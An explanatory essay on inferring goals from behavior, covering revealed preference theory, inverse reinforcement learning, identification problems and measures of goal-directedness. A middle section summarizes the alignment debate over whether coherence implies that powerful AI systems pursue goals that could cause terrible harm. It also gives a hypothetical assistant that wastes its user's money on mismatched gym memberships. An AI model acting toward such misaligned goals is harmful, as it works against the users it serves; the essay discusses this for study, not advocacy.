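# What economic rationalizability results imply about inferring goals from observed behavior

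## What does it mean to explain behavior by a goal?

To explain an agent's behavior by a goal is to find something the agent could have been maximizing. Economists have explained consumers' purchases this way since the nineteenth century, and they call the maximized quantity utility. Machine learning researchers call it reward, and they infer it from the behavior of drivers, people who demonstrate tasks to robots and people who grade a chatbot's answers. To *rationalize* behavior is to give a utility or reward function under which the behavior is optimal or, if choice is noisy, under which it has the observed probabilities. Rationalizability results show which records of behavior have such a function, and how many functions fit a given record. Game theorists also use "rationalizability" for a separate solution concept, introduced by Bernheim and Pearce, which covers the strategies a player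 can justify by some belief about opponents who reason the same way.

### One choice and its record

Suppose a woman at a café can have tea, coffee or juice, and she takes tea. An observer who wants to learn her tastes has to record both that she took tea and that coffee and juice were available. Her receipt would not be enough, because it would look the same if the café had only tea left. *Choice data* record both the option taken and the options available.

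From this record the observer infers that she likes tea at least as well as coffee or juice. This assumes that she took what she liked best among the things she knew she could have. The next day the tea has run out, and she takes coffee rather than juice. If her tastes did not change overnight, the observer can now rank all three drinks, with tea at the top and juice at the bottom. A *utility function* assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options she likes better. Giving tea 3, coffee 2 and juice 0 rationalizes her choices on both days, and so does giving them 10, 2 and 0.

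Suppose that on the third day the café has tea and coffee, and she takes coffee. No fixed ranking without ties fits all three days. The observer might decide that her tastes drift, that she likes variety, or that she was always indifferent between tea and coffee. If she was indifferent, a utility function that gives both of them 2 and juice 0 rationalizes the whole record. Whether these three days count against utility maximization depends on which utility functions the observer allows.

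### Decisions that unfold over time

Drinks are a simple case because today's cup does not affect tomorrow's menu. Where it does, the usual model is a *Markov decision process*, and a good example comes from Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Month after month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust, an economist, got Zurcher's maintenance records for the years from 1974 to 1985 and used 104 of the buses to work out what costs Zurcher was trying to keep down. A Markov decision process has five parts, and in Zurcher's case they are roughly these:

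- The *states* are the situations the agent can be in: here, the miles on an engine since its last replacement.
- The *actions* are the things it can do: keep or replace.
- The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the mileage climbs by an uncertain amount; if he replaces it, the count starts again from zero.
- The *reward function* assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each state $s$ and action $a$. For Zurcher it is a cost with a minus sign: the month's running costs, plus the price of the overhaul if he orders one.
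- The *discount factor* $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the reward of each later period. At 0.99 a month, $100 saved a year from now counts for about $89 today.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "replace at 200,000 miles, keep until then". The model has the agent choose the policy that makes the expected value of $\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)$ as large as possible. It is useful to have a symbol for what a single action is worth once its consequences are counted:

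$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of acting optimally from $s'$ onward. Keeping an old engine may cost less this month than replacing it but still have the lower $Q$, because $Q$ includes the cost of future breakdowns.

An agent that maximizes exactly will, apart from ties, take one action in each state and take it every time. Zurcher's records do not look like that. Within a single group of 1975 buses, he replaced one engine at 121,300 miles and another at 387,300. A rule that looks only at mileage cannot produce such a spread, and a model that allows no noise would have to reject the data outright. The common remedy is *softmax choice*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

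$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If replacing an engine is worth one unit more than keeping it and $\sigma$ is 1, Zurcher replaces it about 73% of the time. As $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, he almost always takes the better action. Economists interpret the noise as information that the observer lacks. For example, Zurcher may have heard a rattle that is not in the mileage log. In much of the machine-learning literature, the noise is instead interpreted as a preference for randomizing one's actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that under standard assumptions the two interpretations yield exactly the same choice probabilities.

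Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that earns high reward. In chess, the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and a program can improve by playing against itself. Nobody has a ready-made reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behavior over time. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend better routes. A *reward model* is learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People mark the better of two chatbot answers, and developers train a function to give the marked answers higher scores, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

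An engineer who wants only to reproduce what a driver did can skip the reward function and fit the policy directly, an approach called imitation learning. Inferring the reward function takes more work, but it may still apply after circumstances change. If the price of a rebuilt engine doubled, a copy of Zurcher's old policy would keep replacing engines at the old mileages. Someone who knew his costs could put in the new price and solve for the policy again.

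### Testing, identification and use

"We inferred the agent's goal" can mean that at least one goal fits the data, that only one goal does, or that all the goals that fit give the same answer to the observer's question. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these meanings.

*Testing* means checking whether any utility function in a stated class fits the observed behavior. The class has to be stated because a wide enough one fits any behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward makes every action optimal. A class has content when it implies a *testable restriction*, a pattern of behavior that it rules out. For example, the class of rankings without ties rules out choosing tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Wednesday. Rust's null hypothesis was likewise that Zurcher's replacements followed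 the optimal rule for some costs of a particular form. Rust also gave two reasons, independent of the fit, to take this hypothesis seriously. Zurcher had more than twenty years' experience to learn from, and his job gave him a reason to get the decision right.

*Identification* is the question of how far unlimited data of a given kind would narrow down the utility or reward function. Even if the woman in the café bought drinks from those menus for fifty years, her purchases would not distinguish the utilities 3, 2 and 0 from 10, 2 and 0. The two functions are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they imply exactly the same behavior in the setting observed.

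Zurcher's case is less artificial but has the same difficulty. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 in the newer buses and about $7,500 in the 1975 buses, yet he replaced the newer buses' engines some 57,600 miles sooner. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster with mileage, which seems right if Zurcher was minimizing costs at all. But running costs in Rust's model include both routine maintenance and the expected damage from a breakdown, including the lost goodwill of stranded passengers. Rust had no data on maintenance spending or breakdowns, and the replacement decision depends only on the total. A manager who dreads angry passengers could therefore make the same decisions about the same buses as one who faces steep repair bills, and another ten years of odometer readings would not help us tell them apart.

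How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to use the utility function for. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 predict which drink the woman takes from a given menu as well as 10, 2 and 0 do. But suppose the café also offers a mystery cup that is equally likely to hold tea or juice. If she goes by average utility, the cup is worth 1.5 under the first function and 5 under the second, while a coffee is worth 2 under both. The first function therefore predicts that she orders the coffee and the second that she takes the gamble, and her recorded choices don't favor either prediction.

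Economists usually want an answer of the second kind, about circumstances that have not yet occurred. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data give almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on gasoline could leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and cut emissions. Denmark had never tried this combination, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than the estimated preferences.

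Cao and colleagues therefore hold that finding *some* reward that matches the observed policy is often not enough, and that valid predictions for a changed environment may require the specific reward the agent faces. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that predicting behavior under new dynamics does not always require the exact reward. It gives a condition on the observed environments and the new one under which any reward that fits the observed behavior is enough. Preparing for every possible change requires knowing nearly everything about the reward, but someone interested in one particular change may need much less and can sometimes check in advance whether the data suffice.

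### Two lines of work

Samuelson began this line of work in economics in 1938. Economists of the time derived demand from utility, which nobody could observe, and he wanted to work from purchases alone. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. Under his weak axiom, a shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another must never buy the second when she could have afforded the first. Houthakker extended this rule in 1950 to longer cycles, in which a first basket is chosen over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. He showed that the extended rule is the strongest test of consistency with utility maximization. Both men assumed that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at every combination of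 prices and income. No one has such data. Afriat's theorem of 1967 dropped the assumption and gave an exact test for a finite list of purchases.

The work on sequential behavior began in engineering. In 1964 Kalman, a control theorist, posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. (A control law is a policy, and a performance index plays the part of the reward.) He solved it for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control. He showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when its return difference, a standard measure of what feedback does to a system, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Some controllers that work well fail this condition. Rust also described his bus paper as solving an "inverse" problem, because he started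 from the replacement schedule and inferred the costs, while operations researchers had started from the costs and derived the best schedule. His procedure guesses the costs, solves for the policy they imply, computes how probable that policy makes Zurcher's actual decisions, and then revises the guess. In machine learning, Russell raised the question in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms. Ng and Russell hoped both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that could learn a skill from an expert. The main obstacle they identified was "degeneracy", the large set of reward functions under which the same policy is optimal. They dealt with it by choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which is a heuristic.

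For a long time these groups had little to do with each other. Rolland and colleagues describe revealed preference theory, which descends from Samuelson, as similar in spirit to IRL, but add that its practitioners have made little use of IRL. The two literatures on sequential decisions are closer, and Rawat and Rust now survey them together. They find the same decision process, the same softmax formula and the same identification problem in both, but economists mostly want to predict the effects of policy changes, while IRL researchers mostly want to train machines. Researchers in both fields also assume that the person they observe is good at pursuing the goal. Rawat and Rust are uneasy about this assumption because AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, beats every human player, so even grandmasters fall short of the perfect optimization in the models. They find relatively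 little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimize imperfectly.

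## Can every behavior be explained by some goal?

Every behavior can be explained by some goal if a goal can be anything at all. There are three ways to construct, for any record of behavior, a goal that the behavior perfectly maximizes, and the proofs take a line or two.

### Recipes for rationalizing anything

The simplest way to explain any behavior by a goal is to give every option the same utility, so that whatever the agent chose is tied for best. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that this works for any list of purchases. A constant reward of $c$ likewise explains any behavior over time, since every policy then earns the same discounted total, $c/(1-\beta)$.

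Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can put an agent into one environment after another and watch what it does in each. No matter how many of these experiments the observer runs, the agent's behavior still fits a constant reward, which would mean it has no preferences. Because an agent with no preferences may behave exactly like one that has them, any algorithm that always recognizes the first kind of agent will get some of the second kind wrong.

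A constant utility leaves it a mystery why the agent did one thing rather than another. Rewarding the agent for following its own policy gets rid of the ties. Suppose the policy picks a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state, and let

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No policy can earn more than 1 in a period. The observed policy earns 1 in every period, and any departure from it loses 1 with no later gain. So the observed policy is the only optimal one.

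This recipe also works for noisy behavior. If the agent's policy $\pi$ gives every action some probability, we can set $r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s)$. The value of a state to a softmax agent is $\sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, up to a constant. With this reward, that value is $\sigma \log 1 = 0$ in every state, so $Q$ equals $r$ and the softmax formula returns the original policy.

Such a reward function only restates the policy. Suppose we say that a fleet manager replaces engines at 200,000 miles because he likes replacing engines at 200,000 miles. This tells us no more about what he would do if prices changed than a record of his past decisions would.

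The remaining recipe changes the description of the options. It can explain even the woman in the café, who reversed her choice between tea and coffee once juice was off the menu. Suppose her options are not drinks but acts such as "taking coffee when the menu is tea and coffee". Write $(x,A)$ for taking $x$ from menu $A$, and give this pair a utility of 1 if she takes $x$ from $A$ and 0 if she doesn't. Each pair belongs to one menu only, so her choices from different menus never concern the same option and cannot conflict. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, observe that once we describe options like this, violating the usual consistency conditions becomes logically impossible. (If she chooses differently from the same menu on two days, we can put the date in as well.)

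For behavior over time, utility can depend on the whole history up to the moment of choice instead of on the menu. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the standard version, in which $U(h,a)$ is 1 if the policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. In a world without chance, an even simpler utility function assigns 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other, which makes that history the one the agent most prefers.

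Of the three, redescribing the options causes the most trouble. An observer can rule out the constant utility by assuming that a shopper prefers more goods to fewer. She can rule out the reward for following a policy by letting the reward depend only on where the agent ends up, not on what it did to get there. Utility maximization gets its content from restrictions like these. But ruling out redescription would require assuming that people don't care about histories or menus, which is false of most people. They care whether they earned money or stole it, and whether they promised to be somewhere. Consistency tests also depend on how the options are described. They look for cases where somebody treated the same option in two different ways, so someone must first decide which options are the same.

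### When are two options the same?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can settle this by looking at choices alone. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known example. A dinner guest can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices violate Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency conditions in economics. It requires that if she chooses nothing over an apple, adding another option should not lead her to take that apple. Her behavior makes sense to anyone who knows that it is polite to leave the last apple, but an observer who doesn't know this would see only that she wants an apple when there are two and not when there is one.

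An older example, from Luce and Raiffa in 1957, looks similar but is easier to deal with. A diner offered steak or fish orders fish. When the waiter adds that there are also frog's legs and snails, the diner switches to steak. He thinks that only good restaurants serve snails and that only good restaurants can cook steak well. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, the longer menu gave him information about the steak. We can describe his options without mentioning the menu, as "a steak of doubtful quality" and "a steak that is probably good", but we can't do the same for the guest, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket.

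Bossert and Suzumura try to save the ordinary theory by listing the choices that a social norm forbids and requiring only that a guest's choice be at least as good as the *permitted* options. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, the fact that a guest leaves it is no evidence about how much she likes apples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that real guests sometimes break the rules. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, although he would have left the last pear. The theory also rules out no behavior if the observer can list any choices as forbidden, because the list can then include everything the guest did not take.

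In the alternative framework that Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer, the observer specifies which changes of menu make a difference to each option. If none do, the framework reduces to the ordinary theory, and the guest is inconsistent. If they all do, every possible pattern of choice is rationalizable. A useful theory has to lie somewhere in between, but the framework doesn't determine where, because it takes the observer's classification as given. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that Sen's point therefore still holds.

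In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Taking the last apple is impolite in a way that taking one of two is not, so the two outcomes can have different utilities for the guest. It is hard to think of a reason why coffee should be better on Wednesdays, so we may not explain away a customer's reversal by treating Wednesday's coffee as a different outcome.

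Broome argued against a view he called moderate Humeanism, on which reason requires our preferences to be coherent but doesn't constrain their content. He thought that coherence forbids nothing if every difference between outcomes may count, and that limiting which differences may count does constrain content. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humean against this argument by arguing that standard decision theory starts from a description of the problem that already captures everything relevant to the agent.

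That reply may well rescue the Humean, but it doesn't much help someone trying to infer a goal. Broome's rule requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about, which no record of choices contains. To use the reply, the observer would have to know what matters to the agent, which is roughly what she was hoping to find out. Broome's rule also seems poorly suited to detecting strange goals. Some people really are superstitious about Wednesdays, and an observer who follows the rule will call them inconsistent when she could have discovered the superstition.

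More observation helps somewhat. If manners explain what the guest did, she should also leave the last pear and the last biscuit, and be less careful about this when she is alone. A utility function defined separately on every basket fits her choices at dinner just as well, but predicts nothing about baskets she hasn't seen.

### Does coherence imply a goal?

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what we intend, have had a long argument about the same point. It starts from the idea that incoherent preferences are expensive. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny to swap her apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few consistency axioms, we can represent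 the agent as maximizing expected utility, meaning the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities. Putting these together, some researchers concluded that very capable AI systems would pursue goals, and would be dangerous for that reason. The argument that Shah set out to rebut goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility follows a strategy that it could have improved on for certain: some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.
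2. An agent much more capable than people won't make mistakes of this kind that people can spot.
3. So it will look to us like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers pursue goals, and a powerful one could do terrible harm if its goal were even slightly wrong.

Shah objects to the move from 3 to 4. The history recipe lets us describe any behavior as maximizing expected utility. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of instructions. Each maximizes some utility function, but none has a goal in the everyday sense, and there is no obvious way to exploit them either. So if we know only that a system maximizes *some* utility function, we can't conclude that it has goals.

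Shah points out that the axioms about gambles don't rule these agents out if the world is deterministic and we only see what the agent does. In that case, the axioms require only that preferences be transitive, and a ranking that puts the actual history at the top is transitive. The theorem would rule out more if utility had to depend on snapshots of the world at a single time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility would take that form. He agrees that nobody would ever build a superintelligent twitching robot, and concludes only that we can't derive this from coherence, because it is a fact about the people who build AI systems.

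Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument "technically sound" but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to identify that connection. She agrees that a coherent agent without goals is logically possible, but says that its probability is what matters, and that coherence could make some kinds of behavior much more likely without ruling out any.

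Grace also argues that behavior isn't coherent just because an onlooker can rationalize it. Coherence depends on what the agent really prefers. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes he can't attend. We could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases above all others. But if the program prefers its user to have more money, both the program and its designers have a reason to change its behavior. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that works against itself wastes effort. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and she notes that people still show well-known inconsistencies after hundreds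 of thousands of years of it.

Grace seems right that preferences can conflict even when behavior looks fine. But her reply relies on evidence from inside the agent. Someone who sees only the purchases can't distinguish a program that made mistakes from one whose goal was this exact sequence. Grace also admits she isn't sure which parts of a system's inner workings should count as its preferences.

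Some later critics instead reject premise 1. The theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two options, but an agent that can't may still avoid sure losses if it refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. Defenders of the original argument appeal to how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning grades a system on what happens later, and a system that keeps returning to where it started gets poor grades, so training should produce systems that care about outcomes. Those who side with Shah mostly accept this. They say it supplies the missing premise, that the system cares about outcomes, but that this premise comes from facts about training and not from any theorem about coherence.

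The fact that a system maximizes a utility function is evidence that it has a goal only if we have already limited what the function can depend on, or if we know something about how the system works or how it came about.

### Goals that help to predict

Another response is to compare explanations that use goals with explanations that don't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do. He called treating it this way the intentional stance, and working out its behavior from physics the physical stance.

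*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his cases. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's colder than the setting" and "keep it close to the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter and lets us predict a good deal.

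Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They define a *device* as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as something that mostly takes the best action for some utility function, with occasional errors. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the devices under consideration, and $M_g$ its probability averaged over all the agents. If the observer starts out with even odds, then

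$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

To use the formula, she needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a model of the environment to work out the best actions, lists of possible goals and possible devices, and a prior weight for every item on both lists.

One test of the method used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to what was in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, and one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1. Mistakes didn't always change the result. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the method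 still classified it as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

The list of goals strongly influenced these results. One triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. Avoiding walls was not on the list of goals, though Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle wanted to do so. Another triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change its goal. When agents had to keep the same goal for the whole trip, the device explanation was strongly favored. When agents could switch goals, the agent explanation was favored by an even larger margin, even though the path and the list of devices were the same.

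A longer list doesn't remove the dependence. In principle the observer could consider every computable device and give more weight to shorter programs. But a program can contain a planner, so anything we can describe as an agent we can also describe as a device at a limited extra cost. She could charge devices for their computing time. Then almost everything may start to look like an agent, because the agents in this scheme get their planning for free, and Orseau and colleagues suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals to compensate. (Simplicity alone does not select the true goal either, which is a separate problem.)

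MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure *how far* a system behaves as if it had a goal. They take a utility function $U$, work out how a softmax agent with that utility would behave at every level of noise $\sigma$, and keep the noise level that best predicts the observed policy. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over guessing at random among the $|A|$ available actions:

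$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{U,\sigma}(a_t|s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability of its predictions is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted perfectly from the cheese's location.

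If we don't know the utility function, we can use the highest score that any function in some class achieves, but this can pick out the wrong goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for reaching any square in a goal region as they enlarged the region. The score for the true reward fell, since almost any sensible route now reached the goal. The highest score in the class stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its movements better than the true reward did.

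Enlarging the class of utility functions can never lower a MEG score, because the score is a maximum over that class. (In Orseau and colleagues' method, by contrast, a longer list of equally weighted goals leaves less prior weight for each.) If the class is rich enough and includes utility functions of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. This is the same problem that arises with a reward for following one's own policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by scoring goals over variables that exclude the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But someone has to choose those variables. If we record only what happens to the cheese, a mouse looking for a warm place to sleep may score close to zero, so a low score doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

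Recordings of behavior are also not enough to compute the measure, because an investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment and see what they bring about. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. An investigator would have to pick something the text affects, such as whether a reader changes her mind, and find out how other texts would have affected it.

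## Which choices rule out a stable utility function, and how demanding is the test?

Once an observer decides which options count as the same, some records of choices fit no stable utility function. Economists can identify these records with exact tests, both for choices from menus and for purchases on a budget. Failing a test refutes the theory that the person maximizes a stable utility function, at least if the observer has described the options correctly. The more easily someone without a stable goal could pass, the less we learn from a pass.

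### Choices from menus

Suppose an observer knows which options a woman would be willing to take from every possible menu of some finite set of options. If she is indifferent, she may be willing to take more than one. Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that if she takes $x$ when $y$ is available, she never takes $y$ when $x$ is available unless she would have been just as willing to take $x$. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, restates the classic result that her choices satisfy this axiom if and only if she always takes the top options in a single complete and transitive ranking. A ranking is complete if it compares every two options. It is transitive if $x$ ranks at least as high as $z$ whenever $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ and $y$ at least as high as $z$.

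Schenone gives two examples of how choices can rule out a stable utility function. A grocery customer takes apples over any other single fruit and never takes dates over another fruit. But when apples, bananas, kiwis and dates are all on offer, she is willing to take either apples or dates. Her choices between pairs of fruits form a ranking, but her choice from all four doesn't follow it. In the second example, a traveler prefers Amsterdam to Brussels but is indifferent between Korea and either city. When all three are available, she will go to Amsterdam or Korea, which fits her choices between pairs. However, those choices don't form a ranking, because if Amsterdam and Brussels are each exactly as good as Korea, they should be as good as each other.

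The test is hard to pass by luck when every menu is on record. Three drinks make four menus with at least two options. If a customer takes exactly one drink from each, there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ possible patterns, and six of them follow a ranking without ties. With four drinks there are 20,736 patterns and only 24 rankings, so a customer who picks at random passes about once in 864 tries.

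Observers rarely see every menu, and the weak axiom can miss contradictions when some are absent. Suppose the record contains only three choices: tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No two of these menus have a pair of drinks in common, so the weak axiom has nothing to compare, although no ranking fits. (A menu with all three drinks would have exposed the problem, because whatever the customer took from it would have lost to something else in a choice between two.)

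Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, introduced a condition called *congruence* that rules out such cycles. An option $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$ if the customer takes $x$ from a menu containing $y$, and indirectly revealed preferred if a chain of such choices leads from $x$ to $y$. Congruence requires that if $x$ is revealed preferred to $y$ in either way, she would also take $x$ from any menu containing both from which she would take $y$. The customer in the example violates congruence because a chain leads from tea through coffee to juice, but she takes juice and refuses tea when she has only those two. Richter proved that a complete, transitive ranking can explain the choices if and only if they satisfy congruence, for options of any kind and any collection of menus.

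Richter's theorem needs more information than most observers have. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) point out in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Richter assumed the observer sees everything a person would be willing to take from each menu, whereas real data usually contain only the one thing she took. Purchases alone therefore can't show whether the woman in the café was inconsistent or indifferent between tea and coffee.

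If no option appears on more than one menu, choices can't rule out a stable utility function, even with perfect information about each menu, because no two choices can conflict. The same was true when we described each option together with its menu. Suppose graders compare two chatbot answers to each of a million questions, and no answer appears twice. Any million verdicts fit some scoring of the answers, unless the developer also assumes something about the scores, such as that similar answers get similar scores.

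### Afriat's theorem

Budgets overlap far more than café menus do, because each contains every combination of goods the shopper can afford. Economists still observe only one purchase per budget, so they keep the assumption that people prefer more goods to fewer, which rules out a constant utility function.

Suppose a shopper spends 9 a week on rice and lentils. In the first week rice costs 1 a kilo and lentils cost 2, and in the second week the prices are the other way round. She buys one kilo of rice and four of lentils in the first week, which we can write as $(1,4)$, and then $(4,1)$ in the second. The second basket would have cost her only 6 in the first week, which would have left 3 to buy more of both goods. So if she was maximizing utility, $(1,4)$ must be strictly better than $(4,1)$. But in the second week $(1,4)$ would have cost 6, and by the same reasoning $(4,1)$ must be strictly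 better. No utility function that increases with the quantities can satisfy both requirements. (A shopper who takes a high price as a sign of quality might well buy like this, much as the diner switched to steak after hearing about the snails.)

In general, let $x^t$ be the basket bought in week $t$ and $p^t$ the prices, and write $p^t \cdot x$ for what basket $x$ costs at those prices. Basket $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$, written $x^t R\, x^s$, if $p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t$. It is strictly revealed preferred, written $x^t P\, x^s$, if $x^s$ would have been strictly cheaper. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any cycle that contains a strict step:

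$$x^{t_1} R\, x^{t_2} R \cdots R\, x^{t_K} \quad \text{and} \quad x^{t_K} P\, x^{t_1}.$$

A cycle with no strict step is allowed because the shopper may be indifferent between all the baskets in it.

Anyone who maximizes a utility function that increases with the quantities will satisfy GARP, since otherwise some basket would have to be better than itself. In 1967 Afriat proved that GARP is also sufficient. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following four statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

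1. Some complete and transitive ranking rationalizes the purchases, and arbitrarily close to every basket there is another that the shopper likes better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each for every week, such that for all weeks $s$ and $t$
$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

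We can think of $u^t$ as the utility of the basket bought in week $t$ and of $\lambda^t$ as the utility of one more unit of money that week. The inequality limits how much better $x^s$ can be than $x^t$. If $x^s$ would have cost more in week $t$, it can be better by at most the utility of the extra money. If $x^s$ would have cost less, it must be worse by at least the utility of the money saved. For the shopper who bought $(1,4)$ and then $(4,1)$, the two inequalities are $u^2 \le u^1 - 3\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 3\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

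Now suppose she had bought $(5,2)$ in the first week and $(2,5)$ in the second. Each basket cost 9 when she bought it and would have cost 12 in the other week. She couldn't have afforded either basket when she bought the other, so her purchases satisfy GARP. Setting $u^1 = u^2 = 0$ and $\lambda^1 = \lambda^2 = 1$ turns both inequalities into $0 \le 3$. (Other numbers would also have worked.)

These numbers are all we need to construct a utility function. The recipe is

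$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right\},$$

which for $a$ kilos of rice and $b$ kilos of lentils gives $U(a,b) = \min\{a + 2b - 9,\ 2a + b - 9\}$. Both $(5,2)$ and $(2,5)$ have a utility of 0. Everything the shopper could afford in the first week satisfies $a + 2b \le 9$, so none of it has a utility above 0, and the same is true in the second week. Hence she bought the best basket she could both times. The general argument is just as short. Afriat's inequalities ensure that $U(x^t) = u^t$, and any basket that was affordable in week $t$ gets at most $u^t$ from that week's term in the formula. Each term increases with the quantities because prices are positive, and the minimum of several linear functions is always concave.

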